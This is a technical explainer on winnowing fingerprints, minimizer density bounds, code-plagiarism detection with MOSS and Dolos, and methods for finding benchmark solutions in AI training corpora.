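Repetitive passages are an exception. In a long string of zeros, all the hashes are equal, so the rightmost minimum is always the newest hash in the window, and winnowing keeps nearly every one. Normalised code can have the same problem. A long table of numbers in a contest solution becomes `N , N , N , N` and so on, which contains only two distinct k-grams, so plain winnowing would keep every second hash.

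Schleimer and colleagues solved this with robust winnowing, the version that MOSS uses. When hashes in a window tie for the minimum, it keeps the one chosen in the previous window if that is among them, and otherwise takes the rightmost. On the string of zeros, the density falls from almost 1 to 1/w. On the web pages, it fell only from 0.019855 to 0.019829, because most text is less repetitive. The change to the C code replaces one "less than or equal to" with "less than".

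Robust winnowing is not strictly local, because its choice of hash also depends on the previous window. It still finds every shared run of t tokens, since it selects the same hash value from identical windows in both documents. The two fingerprints may come from different places within the run, up to w − 1 positions apart, so a program that displays the matching passages has to allow for the offset.

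In a sample of 20,000 pages, 82% of the fingerprints occurred once, 14% twice and 2% three times. One k-gram occurred 3,270 times. The most common k-grams came from website menus, legal notices and repetitive strings, so a match on one of them is weak evidence of copying.

### Whether another rule could keep fewer

A lower density would mean a smaller index with the same guarantee. Schleimer and colleagues proved that no local algorithm can have a density below 1.5/(w + 1), again for independent random hashes. They consider two windows that start w + 1 places apart, with a single hash between them. The windows do not overlap, so the choices in them are independent. Let X and Y be the positions of the chosen hashes within the left and right windows. If Y is at least as large as X, at least w hashes lie between the two fingerprints, enough to fill a window, so the algorithm must choose another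 fingerprint there. By symmetry, this happens more than half the time. Each stretch of w + 1 hashes therefore contains more than 1.5 fingerprints on average.

Winnowing keeps a third more fingerprints than this lower bound requires. Because the proof covers only non-overlapping windows, Schleimer and colleagues suspected the bound was too weak and conjectured that the true minimum for every local algorithm was 2/(w + 1).

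Most later work on this question comes from genomics, where biologists independently invented the same method at about the same time to find overlaps between pieces of DNA. They call the selected k-grams minimizers. They found that the conjecture is false on real strings. Neighbouring k-grams overlap in all but one character, so their hashes are not independent, and a rule that uses this overlap can select k-grams that are further apart.

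Kille, Groot Koerkamp and colleagues (2024), in *A near-tight lower bound on the density of forward sampling schemes*, compared the best rules then available with winnowing, at the usual settings of three DNA programs:

| Program and settings | Winnowing, 2/(w + 1) | Best rule | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken2 (w = 5, k = 31) | 0.333 | 0.226 | 0.222 |
| SSHash (w = 12, k = 20) | 0.154 | 0.120 | 0.108 |
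| minimap2 (w = 19, k = 19) | 0.100 | 0.079 | 0.077 |

The best density for Kraken2 is below 1.5/(w + 1), which is 0.25 for w = 5. This does not contradict the proof, which applies only to independent hashes.

The mod-minimizer is the best rule for Kraken2 and SSHash. *Background on low-density minimizers* explains that the rule first finds the smallest run of t characters in the window, where t is less than k. If that run begins at position j, the rule selects the k-gram at position j mod w, the remainder when j is divided by w. As the window moves right, j and the remainder fall by one at each step, so the rule keeps selecting the same k-gram. Once the remainder reaches 0, the next step returns it to w − 1, and the rule selects the k-gram w places further along, the widest spacing the guarantee allows. For a fixed w, the density approaches 1/w as k grows. If k is smaller than w, the rule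 has no advantage over winnowing.

The lower bound in the table is for forward schemes, local rules whose choice never moves backwards as the window advances. Winnowing is one of them. Kille and colleagues proved that the density of a forward scheme is at least

```
d ≥ ⌈(w + k) / w⌉ / (w + k)
```

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. Two neighbouring windows together span w + k characters, and in a forward scheme these characters alone determine whether the second window adds a fingerprint. Imagine such a string joined into a ring. The ring has w + k k-grams, and any w in a row must include a fingerprint, so it needs at least (w + k)/w fingerprints, rounded up. Averaging over all possible rings gives the density on random text.

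For k = 1 the bound is exactly 2/(w + 1), because a ring of w + 1 places needs at least two fingerprints. This case matches the original paper's assumption if each independent random hash counts as a single character. Under that assumption, the conjecture is therefore true for forward schemes, and winnowing is optimal among them. The conjecture is false for schemes that can use the overlap between k-grams.

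Local rules that may move backwards are harder to analyze. Kille and colleagues found eight combinations of settings in which such a rule has a lower density than every forward scheme, but the largest reduction was from 0.375 to 0.371. Their general bound for these rules is 3/(2w + 1) when k = 1 and w is at least 3, only slightly better than the original 1.5/(w + 1). Groot Koerkamp wrote in 2026 that this case was still not well understood.

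The formula 2/(w + 1) can also fail for winnowing itself if k is very small compared with w. Winnowing has to keep every occurrence of the lowest-ranked k-gram, which appears about once in σ^k places in random text with σ different characters, however large the window is. Zheng, Kingsford and Marçais (2021), in *Lower Density Selection Schemes via Small Universal Hitting Sets*, call the formula very inaccurate in that range. According to their 2023 survey, the formula is safe to use if k exceeds about three times the logarithm of w to base σ. With 50 kinds of token and w = 100, a k of 4 is enough, so copy detectors with a k of 20 or so easily meet this condition. *Expected Density of Random Minimizers* (Golan and Shur, 2024) leaves open how the density behaves at intermediate window sizes when w is larger than k.

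If code tokens behaved like random characters, a better rule with k = w = 19 would keep about a fifth fewer fingerprints than winnowing. That reduction would be useful in an index of billions of files, but the rule would not find more copies because the guarantee threshold would stay the same.

### The arithmetic of edits

A selection rule can find a copy only if at least one of the copied k-grams survives the edits. Changing one token alters every k-gram that contains it, which is k of them in the middle of a program and fewer near the ends. Inserting a token breaks the k-grams that span the insertion point, of which there are at most k − 1. An unchanged run of g tokens keeps g − k + 1 k-grams if g is at least k, and none otherwise.

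A copyist can therefore remove every match from a program of n tokens by changing every k-th token, which takes n/k changes, rounded down. Removing the guarantee of a match takes fewer changes, n/t rounded down, because they only need to leave no unchanged run of t tokens. Winnowing may still find such a copy, but a k-gram that survives the edits may not be a fingerprint in both versions, because the edits give neighbouring k-grams new hashes, and one of these may be smaller.

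The table applies this to a solution of 40 tokens, about the length of the function `largest_gap`. Each row uses the largest w that still lets winnowing find every complete copy, so t is always 40.

| k | w | Density | k-grams in the solution | Left after one change in the middle | Changes that leave none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 | 0.063 | 31 | 21 | 4 |
| 20 | 21 | 0.091 | 21 | 1 | 2 |
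| 30 | 11 | 0.167 | 11 | 0 | 1 |

A small k looks better in every column because it tolerates more edits and needs fewer fingerprints, but it produces more coincidental matches. In informal tests with MOSS, Schleimer and colleagues found a sharp threshold in k for each type of document. At the threshold, the reported matches were probably copies, while at a slightly smaller k many obvious false positives appeared. They give no figures for code, but a k of 10 is probably too small, since most of the 13-token matches in *CIDR* seemed to be common idioms.

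The price program from the previous section has 75 tokens, so four well-placed changes would remove every match for k = 17. For k = 20, the copy with all three structural changes keeps eight k-grams, but they consist almost entirely of the code that reads the input, which an honest contestant might well have written the same way. A k small enough to catch the shorter matching runs would also match many unrelated programs.

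## Finding copied submissions in contests and courses

A shared fingerprint shows only that two programs have a run of code in common. To decide whether someone copied, an organiser has to collect the matches for each pair of submissions, set aside those with an innocent explanation, and read the code. MOSS and Dolos automate the first two steps.

### From fingerprints to suspicious pairs

Suppose that four students, A to D, start from the same template, and that winnowing keeps these invented fingerprints, listed in the order in which they occur:

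```
Template   204
A          204 311 389 517
B          204 402 858
C          204 640 311 389 725 517
D          204 517 933
```

As Schleimer and colleagues describe it, MOSS first builds an inverted index, which stores the document and line number of every fingerprint. Here, C3 simply means the third fingerprint of submission C:

```
204 → template, A1, B1, C1, D1
311 → A2, C3
389 → A3, C4
402 → B2
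517 → A4, C6, D2
640 → C2
725 → C5
858 → B3
933 → D3
```

MOSS then fingerprints every submission again and looks up each fingerprint in the index. For A, it finds 311 and 389 in C, and 517 in both C and D. It discards 204 because the template has a special ID in the index, and any match with the template counts as permitted copying. Sorting the remaining matches by document gives three for the pair A–C and one for A–D. The look-ups for C and D add one match for C–D, and B matches no other submission.

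Up to this point, MOSS has not compared any two programs directly. This saves a lot of work because 1,000 submissions form 499,500 pairs, and MOSS never assembles the matches for pairs below the user's threshold. Dolos calculates the similarity of every pair, and Maertens and colleagues report that it becomes noticeably slower above 1,000 files. This range is enough for most courses but not for a large contest.

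A search can also save time by looking up only a few of a submission's smallest fingerprints. Like Heintze's selection rule, this method is useful mainly for finding near-copies of whole programs.

The tool compare50, from Harvard's introductory programming course, deletes a template's contents from every submission before comparing the submissions. It also accepts an archive of old submissions, which it compares with the new ones but not with each other. Contest entrants may also have code in common, such as a standard routine for reading input quickly. Ethan Dickey, who teaches competitive programming at Purdue University, ignores matches on such a routine (*The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming*, 2025).

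Finally, MOSS merges adjacent matches. Fingerprints 311 and 389 are consecutive in both A and C, so they become one longer match. Fingerprint 517 remains separate because C has 725 in between. The shared code usually extends a little past the outermost fingerprints, so a merged match misses some code at each end. Schleimer and colleagues suggest using a slower, exact algorithm on pairs identified by fingerprints to find the full extent of each match.

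### Similarity scores

MOSS ranks pairs by the number of fingerprints they share, so A–C comes first with three. It also reports a percentage for each file. Schleimer and colleagues do not publish the exact formula, but a percentage based on fingerprints is the number of matches divided by the number of fingerprints in that file. Dolos combines both files into one score. If F is the number of fingerprints in a file and M the number of those that match the other file, the formulas are:

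```
share of A that matches C  =  M_A / F_A                  =  3/3  =  100%
share of C that matches A  =  M_C / F_C                  =  3/5  =   60%
Dolos similarity           =  (M_A + M_C) / (F_A + F_C)  =  6/8  =   75%
```

The separate percentages show that C contains everything in A, which can't be seen from the combined score. All three figures exclude the template. Including it would raise the combined score for A–C to 80% and give B and D, which have nothing else in common, a score of 33%.

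Dolos also reports the number of shared fingerprints and the longest unbroken run of them, according to *Measuring code similarity*. These figures help because a short program can have a high percentage of matches on very little evidence, although the count tends to be higher for long programs. With k = 20 and w = 21, for example, a 40-token solution has one window and therefore one fingerprint, so its share of matches can only be 0 or 100%.

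No single threshold suits every assignment, because honest solutions resemble each other more for some problems than for others. Dolos therefore estimates a threshold for each batch. It finds each file's highest similarity to any other submission and plots these scores as a histogram. If some submissions were copied, Maertens and colleagues expect two overlapping bell curves, one for honest work in the lower half of the scale and one for copies near the top. Dolos places the threshold roughly where the curves cross, and the teacher can move it.

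### The decision about copying

Maertens and colleagues think the hardest part of dealing with plagiarism is gathering enough convincing evidence, and they designed Dolos's displays to help teachers do this. Dolos shows two programs side by side. It can highlight the matching passages, which is useful if someone has moved blocks around, or the differences, which is better for near-identical files. It also groups linked pairs into clusters, since ten students who share one solution produce 45 separate pairs. If the teacher supplies submission times, Dolos arranges each cluster on a timeline, which may help identify the original author.

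Dickey's course shows how much staff time it still takes to check for copying. It has about 100 students and sets four problems a week, each with around 80 final submissions. An assistant spends about an hour per problem on the MOSS run, and Dickey spends another 5 to 10 minutes on each case. In 80% of the flagged cases, the copying was easy to see. In another 19%, closer reading showed that a student had rewritten someone else's solution. The remaining 1% were false alarms. Larger classes need more filtering. In a class of about 250 that Dickey cites, MOSS produced around 1,000 pairs to examine, which the staff narrowed to about 100 suspicious cases and then to between 20 and 40 confirmed ones.

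If the code does not settle the matter, Dickey interviews the student. The most useful question is where the student got stuck and how they fixed the bug, because students who copied can rarely answer it. In spring 2025, 15 students submitted code using an advanced technique that the course had not taught. Interviews showed that four understood it and had written their own code. The other 11 had got the idea from ChatGPT and typed in their own versions, so MOSS had flagged few of them.

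Dickey does not try to catch students who put more effort into disguising a copy than solving the problem would have taken. They probably had to understand the code to change it that much, and their work is hard to distinguish from that of two students who discussed a solution and then wrote it separately, which the course allows.

### What contest platforms disclose

Codeforces automatically checks submissions for copying but does not disclose its algorithm or threshold. A contestant called Autreekt posted the notice that the site sends. It names the two matching submissions, says the contestant's solution "significantly coincides" with another, and calls this a clear violation of the rules. Accidental leaks count too, such as when a contestant tests code on a website that makes it public by default. The only defence the notice allows is conclusive evidence that both solutions drew on a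 source published before the contest. The contestant has to present this evidence in a comment under the site's post about the round.

Without a score, contestants can do little but argue about how alike the programs look. Dawnq publicly appealed for a friend whose submission had matched those of two strangers, insisting that the code was obviously different. Entar (2024), in *Bug in Codeforces Plagiarism Checking System*, complained that the site flags everyone who uses the same permitted public code except the first to submit it. Entar estimated the threshold at about 70%, but Codeforces has not confirmed this.

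Kattis, which hosts contests and university courses, compares each new submission with all earlier submissions to the same problem, including those from other universities. This wide search can catch a student who copies from an earlier year, but it also increases the chance of a coincidental match on a well-known problem. Dickey describes Kattis's method as a combination of hashes and n-grams (another name for k-grams) but gives no threshold.

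In *JudgeDB Technical Regulations*, Gienieczko (2025) warns users of a contest server at the Technical University of Munich that their code may be sent to MOSS. Some organisers write their own tools, as Gniazdowski and Boniecki did in Warsaw (*Detection of a Source Code Plagiarism in a Student Programming Competition*, 2018). Grok Learning's teaching platform can check every saved version of a student's program (*How do I use Grok's plagiarism detection system?*), which could expose someone who pasted in a friend's solution and disguised it afterwards.

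Teaching and hiring platforms tend to let their users decide whether a submission was copied. In Artemis' *Plagiarism checks*, tutors can adjust the similarity threshold, and they read each flagged case before accepting or rejecting it. Qualified's *Detecting Cheating*, written for companies that test job applicants, treats a high score as a risk to investigate, not as proof. None of these platforms describes a separate rule for short or easy problems, where coincidental matches are most likely.

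### How accurate the tools are

Schleimer and colleagues wrote in 2003, after several years of running MOSS, that "False positives (hash collisions) have never been reported". Here a false positive is a match between two passages that are actually different, so the claim does not imply that every match was the result of copying. Dickey cites a 2024 analysis by Hicks and colleagues in which MOSS flagged 93% of the submissions to some exercises with solutions of about ten lines. There was no evidence of cheating, and the students had arrived at the same short answer on their own.

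The paper's claim about missed copies is just as narrow. Schleimer and colleagues traced every reported failure to a bug or a user's misunderstanding, but they counted a missed passage as a failure only if MOSS should have found it. If a student rewrites a program until no long passage matches, MOSS can work as designed and still miss the copy. The 1% false-alarm rate at Purdue is similarly limited because it covers only cases someone flagged.

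Controlled tests can also measure missed copies, because the researchers know which programs are copies. But the results depend on the threshold. Sağlam and Schmid (2025), in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, object that researchers can make almost any tool look good by setting a single threshold after seeing the scores. *A quantitative comparison of program plagiarism detection tools* (2017), which covered MOSS, JPlag and five other tools, partly avoided this problem by also measuring precision and recall across a range of thresholds. Sağlam and Schmid instead look at how far the scores of copies are from those of unrelated programs.

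They tested JPlag on six sets of student programs in Java and C++, making more than four million comparisons. They left MOSS out of this main test because its code is secret and it returns only some of the scores. They left out Dolos partly because it could not handle programs with several files. In a smaller test on one set of Java programs, they ran all three tools on copies with extra statements inserted. All three gave the copies low scores that overlapped with those of unrelated programs. Maertens and colleagues describe the first version of Dolos as competitive with other tools in accuracy, so there is little reason to expect any of the three to be much harder to deceive than the others.

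### Disguised copies

Inserting statements that do nothing is an effective way to break up matches. Programs can do this automatically, so the copyist no longer needs to understand the code. Earlier researchers used such a program to disguise a copy. In both MOSS and JPlag, its similarity to the source fell below the average for unrelated student solutions.

Sağlam and Schmid tested two defences that work with JPlag. Before the comparison, token sequence normalisation uses the dependence graph described earlier to delete statements that have no effect and put independent statements into a standard order. Subsequence match merging runs after the comparison and joins neighbouring matches across small gaps, whatever caused them.

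The table gives median similarities, in per cent, for one of their sets, 626 student programs that play noughts and crosses. The programs average 236 lines.

| Pairs compared | JPlag alone | With normalisation | With merging | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated student programs | 6.1 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Source and copy with inserted statements | 5.3 | 99.5 | 22.4 | 99.5 |
| Source and automatically refactored copy | 13.9 | 13.1 | 25.5 | 25.3 |
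| Source and copy altered by GPT-4 | 28.2 | 28.0 | 39.0 | 38.1 |
| Two programs written by GPT-4 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 28.9 | 28.2 |

Without the defences, a copy with inserted statements was rated less similar to its source than two unrelated programs were to each other. Normalisation undid almost all of the effect of the insertions, except on the two C++ sets, where it raised the median similarity to only 39% and 43%. Adding merging brought both to about 74%.

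Refactoring rewrites working code, for example by swapping the branches of a condition or moving an expression into a new variable. Normalisation did not help against it, since it only removes useless statements and reorders independent ones. Merging helped, but it also raised the median similarity of unrelated programs by 0.8 to 6.6 points across the six sets, an increase that Sağlam and Schmid consider too small to matter in practice.

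Longer programs are also harder to disguise. In the set with the longest programs, which average 1,529 lines, refactored copies still had a median similarity of 35% without any defence, and their similarity overlapped with that of honest work only in outliers. Sağlam and Schmid think complex changes are harder to apply throughout a long program.

For the copies altered by GPT-4, Sağlam and Schmid wrote 15 prompts, with requests ranging from small structural changes to a new implementation. JPlag alone gave median similarities from 20% to 67%, depending mainly on the assignment. Merging helped in most sets, but in one C++ set the median for copies was still only about 10 percentage points above that for unrelated programs. GPT-4 was released in 2023, and a newer model might disguise a program more thoroughly.

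### Submissions written by a model

If a student gets a solution from a model, the index may contain no matching submission, however well the tool normalises code. At Purdue, neither MOSS nor Kattis flagged a C++ solution that used techniques far beyond the student's other work. The student could not explain it and eventually admitted using ChatGPT. Dickey also cites an experiment in which MOSS found ChatGPT's solutions less similar to students' programs than those programs were to each other. Codeforces restricts contestants' use of AI tools, but comparing submissions can't reveal a violation if the model's code is new.

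One remedy is to add likely sources to the batch. Dickey adds about five solutions from GitHub and three to five from ChatGPT to each MOSS run, and this has caught quite a few students. The extra solutions have to be added as ordinary submissions because MOSS discards any match with a template. The method works only if the student's code resembles one of the samples, and AI answers to the same question vary between models and between requests.

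Students' programs may also match each other if the students used the same model. Sağlam and Schmid had GPT-4 write 50 solutions to each of three assignments from the description alone. JPlag's median similarity was 20% to 33% for pairs of these solutions, compared with 0% to 6% for pairs of students' programs. The two defences widened the gap by up to 8.9 points, although neither was designed for this purpose. But the ranges of scores still overlapped, and a score of 20% would not stand out in a class where some honest pairs score higher. If only one student used the model, there would be no such match.

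Detectors that examine one program at a time don't need a second copy, but *PasteTrace* (2025) describes detectors of model-written code as unreliable, with a high rate of false positives. Dickey relies on other signs, such as a sudden change in a student's style, a correct answer on the first attempt, or carefully punctuated comments on nearly every line. A normaliser would delete those comments.

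## Searching a training corpus for a short solution

Contest submissions tend to be similar in length, whereas a copy of a 40-token benchmark solution may be inside a file of thousands of tokens. The useful measure is therefore containment, the share of the solution that appears in the file. Resemblance compares the whole solution with the whole file, so it can give the wrong file a higher score.

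A common measure of resemblance is Jaccard similarity, the number of fingerprints that two documents share divided by the number that occur in either. Suppose a solution has six fingerprints. A long file with 300 fingerprints contains the whole solution. A short, unrelated file also has six fingerprints, and one of them happens to match.

| Measure | Long file containing the solution | Short unrelated file |
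|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 6/300 = 2% | 1/11 = 9% |
| Containment of the solution | 6/6 = 100% | 1/6 = 17% |

Winnowing can measure either. Schleimer and colleagues point out that a search tests for containment if it looks up all the query's fingerprints. The size of the index is a harder problem.

### The size of the index

Take a corpus of 10^12 tokens, with k = 25 and 16 bytes per fingerprint, enough for a 64-bit hash and a 64-bit position. Winnowing keeps 2/(w + 1) of the hashes, so the window size determines both the storage and the guarantee threshold:

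```
w = 100:  10^12 × 2/101 × 16 bytes = 0.32 TB    t = 100 + 25 − 1 = 124 tokens
w = 16:   10^12 × 2/17  × 16 bytes = 1.88 TB    t =  16 + 25 − 1 =  40 tokens
```

The first index is small, but many benchmark solutions are shorter than 124 tokens, and it would catch only some of these, by chance. A 40-token solution has 16 k-grams. If the search looks up all of them, the chance that at least one is in the index is a little under a third, assuming random hashes.

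The second index guarantees a match for `largest_gap`, which has exactly 40 tokens, but only if the copy is complete after normalisation. All 16 of its k-grams include the ten tokens in the middle, so a change to any of those ten prevents a match. The index takes 1.9 TB, which fits on one ordinary disk. The same settings would need about 52 TB for the larger Stack v3, if its 110 TB of text averages four bytes per token.

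A search with a short query can also use a smaller index. Keeping only every 50th hash is unreliable when both documents are thinned this way, but it works if only the corpus is thinned and the search looks up every k-gram of the query.

Marone and Van Durme (2023), in *Data Portraits*, use this idea to record what a training corpus contains. They cut the corpus into non-overlapping pieces of 50 characters and test the query at every offset. Any shared string of 99 characters must include one whole piece, so the search always finds it. They store the pieces in a Bloom filter, an array of bits in which hash functions choose the bits to set for each piece. The filter never misses a stored piece, and with their settings it wrongly reports an absent piece as present about once in 1,000 look-ups. Their filter for the code used to train the model StarCoder takes 26 GB for about 800 GB of code.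 It stores no positions, so an investigator learns that a string was in the corpus but can't look up the file that contained it.

The same reasoning applies to an index with positions. If it stores every s-th k-gram of the corpus, any shared run of s + k − 1 tokens contains a stored k-gram. With s = 16 and k = 25, a search is again guaranteed to find any shared run of 40 tokens, and the index takes 1.0 TB, about half as much as with winnowing. Winnowing is worth the extra space when an organiser wants to compare every document with every other. When a search starts from one short function, 16 look-ups take little time, so the smaller index is enough.

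### N-gram overlap

Developers who decontaminate their own data usually index the benchmark, which is tiny, instead of the corpus. They then read through the corpus once. A benchmark of 1,000 tasks with 150 tokens each has fewer than 150,000 k-grams, so there is no need to discard any.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search that uses an inverted index of hashed 8-grams from the benchmarks. The developers look for a matching 8-gram in each training document and extend any match token by token. They scanned their data for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which they report results. In the datasets where removal had finished, they found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents.

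The drawback is that every new benchmark requires another pass over the corpus. An index of the corpus can be reused to answer later questions, including where a model's output might have come from.

The most common length is 13 tokens. The strictest rule, which the builders of *CIDR* applied, removes a file if it shares a single 13-gram with any benchmark solution. The rule removed 907 files, and the final training set had 258,484 documents. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) uses a ratio instead. For a benchmark item e and a training sample x, with G standing for the set of distinct 13-grams in each, the formula is:

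```
leakage ratio = |G_e ∩ G_x| / |G_e|
```

This is containment, so the length of the training file doesn't matter. But the item e is the prompt and solution joined together, and the prompt may be longer than the solution. With 80 tokens of prompt and 40 of solution, e has 108 13-grams if none repeats. A repository that holds the complete solution without the prompt matches only 28 of them, or 26%.

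Another rule ignores common n-grams. In its decontamination experiment, *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) treated a match as contamination only if the matching n-gram occurred fewer than 10 times in the corpus. This excludes matches on boilerplate, but a benchmark solution that people have posted in dozens of repositories would also count as common and stay in the corpus.

None of these rules matches renamed code unless the developers normalise it first, and names are frequent in code. Gurioli and colleagues counted an average of 16 identifiers in a 60-token fragment. The function `largest_gap` and its renamed copy `max_jump`, the type 2 clone shown at the beginning, share at most six consecutive tokens. None of the solution's 28 13-grams match, although all of them would after normalisation. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) acknowledges the same limit for prose, because its 13-gram check captures verbatim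 overlap and can't rule out paraphrased leakage.

### Substring matching

Substring matching works on characters, so it does not depend on how a tokeniser divides the text. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) extract 50-character strings from a benchmark item, starting a new one at each word, and calculate the share that occur somewhere in the corpus. They call an item clean if the share is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious otherwise. The strings may match in different documents, so the share describes the corpus as a whole, not any single file.

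A 50-character string is long enough to be distinctive in ordinary text. In a large sample of the Pile, a collection of mostly English text, Marone and Van Durme found that only about 1.6% of 50-character strings occurred more than once. The figure was 7.5% for 25 characters and 79% for 10. Code is more repetitive, but they give no separate figures for it.

Renaming identifiers also defeats this method. The longest string shared by `largest_gap` and `max_jump` is 16 characters long, and half of those characters are indentation. The search can also miss a copy that keeps the old names but changes the layout, unless it removes spacing. Marone and Van Durme normalise whitespace so that code still matches at a different indentation level. Xu and colleagues search the raw text and warn that small textual differences may hide contamination.

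### MinHash

MinHash estimates the Jaccard similarity of two documents without comparing their full sets of n-grams. It passes all the n-grams of a document through a hash function and keeps only the smallest result. For two sets A and B,

```
Pr[ min h(A) = min h(B) ] = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|
```

because the n-gram with the smallest hash is equally likely to be any member of the combined set, and the two minimums agree exactly when that n-gram belongs to both. Repeating this with, say, 100 hash functions gives 100 numbers per document, and the share of positions at which two documents agree estimates their similarity.

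This makes MinHash very good at finding near-copies of whole files, and many developers use it to remove duplicates from training data. It is poorly suited to finding a short solution in a long file. A typical cut-off is a similarity of 0.8. `largest_gap` has 28 distinct 13-grams, so a file that contains a perfect copy can meet the cut-off only if it has at most 35, which is a file of 47 tokens. In a file with 1,000 distinct 13-grams, the similarity would be under 0.03.

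Renaming lowers the score further because MinHash compares the same n-grams as the overlap methods. A developer could normalise names first, but the length of the surrounding file would still hide the match.

### Suffix arrays

A suffix array makes it possible to find a string of any length. A suffix is the part of a text from some position to the end, and the array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes in alphabetical order. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example `banana$`, where `$` marks the end and sorts first:

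```
position   suffix
6          $
5          a$
3          ana$
1          anana$
0          banana$
4          na$
2          nana$
```

Every occurrence of a string begins some suffix, so all its occurrences are next to each other in this list. A search for `ana` finds positions 3 and 1. Because the list is sorted, the search can halve the remaining range at each step, so searching a corpus of 10^12 tokens takes about 40 steps.

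*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses suffix arrays to trace a model's output to its training data. For each position in the output, the program searches for all the text from there to the end. That text almost never occurs in the corpus, but the search shows where it would belong in the array's sorted list of suffixes. One of the two neighbours there shares the longest beginning with it of any suffix in the corpus, so a single search gives the longest match from that position. The system covers all 4.6 trillion tokens of one model's training data and takes an average of 4.46 seconds for an answer of about 458 tokens.

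Liu and colleagues designed it for prose, and two of its rules are awkward for code. A match may contain a line break or a full stop only at its end, so it can't span two lines of a function. The system also keeps only the least common matches, one for every 20 tokens of output. For a 40-token function, it keeps two matches, each within a single line.

The index is large, at seven bytes per token according to *Infini-gram* (2024), which introduced the search engine behind OLMoTrace. The token takes two bytes and its entry in the suffix array takes five. Xu and colleagues reduce this with an FM-index, which stores the text in a rearranged, compressed form, keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array and computes the others when needed. Their indexes are 44% of the size of the text. One machine would have taken 50 days to index all 46 TB of their data. Searches are slower than with a full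 suffix array, and counting the occurrences of a 1,000-character string took 8 to 25 seconds, depending on the corpus.

The next table compares the options for 10^12 tokens of code. The last row assumes that each normalised token takes one byte and that normalised code compresses as well as web text, which may be optimistic.

| Index | Size | Shortest match it is certain to find |
|---|---|---|
| All hashes, k = 25 | 16 TB | 25 tokens |
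| Suffix array | 7 TB | Any length |
| Winnowing, k = 25, w = 16 | 1.9 TB | 40 tokens |
| Every 16th k-gram, k = 25 | 1.0 TB | 40 tokens |
| Winnowing, k = 25, w = 100 | 0.32 TB | 124 tokens |
| FM-index of normalised tokens | 0.44 TB | Any length |

Winnowing is therefore not an obvious choice for finding short solutions. Its main advantage over the FM-index is speed, since a 40-token query may need only one look-up. It tolerates renaming because the code is normalised first, and a developer could build any of these indexes from normalised code. OLMoTrace and *Infini-gram mini* miss renamed copies because they index the text as written.

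### HybridSourceTracker

Gurioli and colleagues handle renamed code differently. Their system, HybridSourceTracker, uses a neural network to find likely sources and then ranks them using winnowing.

The network, SourceTracker, has 300 million parameters and turns a piece of code into a vector of 1,024 numbers. It learned to give a 60-token fragment a vector close to that of the snippet it came from. Half of the training fragments had some words replaced. A vector database returns the 100 snippets whose vectors are closest to the query's. Winnowing then fingerprints those 100 and ranks them by Jaccard similarity to the query. Riddell and colleagues also used two stages to search open corpora, but they chose their candidates by edit distance.

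The main test used 100,000 snippets from The Stack v2. The researchers cut a fragment out of a snippet, renamed some of its words in half the cases, and measured how high each method ranked the original snippet. They scored the methods by mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 1 if the right snippet comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if third, and 0 if the method doesn't return it. The table gives the averages in per cent.

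| Query length in tokens | SourceTracker alone | Winnowing alone | HybridSourceTracker | OLMoTrace, renamed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.5 | 20.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 |
| 15 | 21.9 | 46.0 | 35.0 | 31.4 |
| 30 | 53.8 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 39.2 |
| 60 | 81.2 | 84.2 | 89.6 | 44.3 |
| 120 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 95.4 | 53.4 |
| 240 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 98.2 | 59.1 |
| 480 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 99.3 | 67.3 |

The hybrid matches winnowing at 30 tokens and is 5.4 points ahead at 60. A typical short benchmark solution falls between these lengths. With shorter queries, the hybrid does worse than winnowing because the vector search often fails to pass on the original snippet. Averaged over all lengths, the vector search left the original out of its 100 candidates about a fifth of the time.

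OLMoTrace scores best on 7-token fragments, which seldom contain a renamed word, but falls far behind as fragments get longer. Gurioli and colleagues explain that each new name breaks the query into short pieces that many files share. The comparison is not quite fair, because the OLMoTrace scores are for renamed code only, while the other columns mix renamed and verbatim queries. This difference probably accounts for little of the 45-point gap at 60 tokens, since renaming lowered the other methods' scores by only a few points. OLMoTrace's rule about line breaks may also have lowered its scores, if the test kept it.

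The researchers also varied the probability of replacing each eligible word. As it rose from 10% to 60%, winnowing's score, averaged over all lengths, fell from 66.1 to 61.6 and the hybrid's from 72.6 to 68.6. These averages don't fit well with the main table, which uses a 20% probability. In that table winnowing averages 71.9, slightly more than the hybrid's 71.0, but in this test it scores almost seven points less than the hybrid at 20%. The size of the hybrid's advantage is therefore uncertain.

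### Limits of the test

The simulated renaming is mild, so the small loss it causes is only weak evidence that the search can handle renamed code. The procedure considers only words of at least four characters that occur at least three times in the fragment, and in the main test it replaces each with a probability of 20%. In `largest_gap`, only `nums` and `best` qualify, so the function's name and the variables `a` and `b` would never change. When the procedure runs, both qualifying words stay unchanged 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Half of the queries skip it, so 82% of queries with this function would be exact copies. Even with a replacement probability of 60%, the procedure would leave the function unchanged about one time in six.

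The winnowing settings also differ greatly from those of a normal copy detector. Gurioli and colleagues set k to 5 characters and w to 4, which they call the standard MOSS configuration. These are the values from the song-line example in the original winnowing paper, which used k = 50 and w = 100 in its experiments on web pages. Schleimer and colleagues do not publish the settings that MOSS uses for code. With k = 5 and w = 4, the guarantee threshold is eight characters, so any two programs containing `return best` are certain to match.

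Short k-grams probably explain much of the tolerance for renaming. A new name changes only the k-grams that overlap it, and the keywords and brackets in between still match. Gurioli and colleagues describe removing comments and spacing but do not mention replacing names with a constant. With that step, consistent renaming would have had no effect, even with a much larger k. Their experiment therefore tests winnowing as a loose measure of similarity, which is reasonable for ranking 100 candidates, but not as a way to find the long, normalised matches that an investigator would want as evidence of copying.

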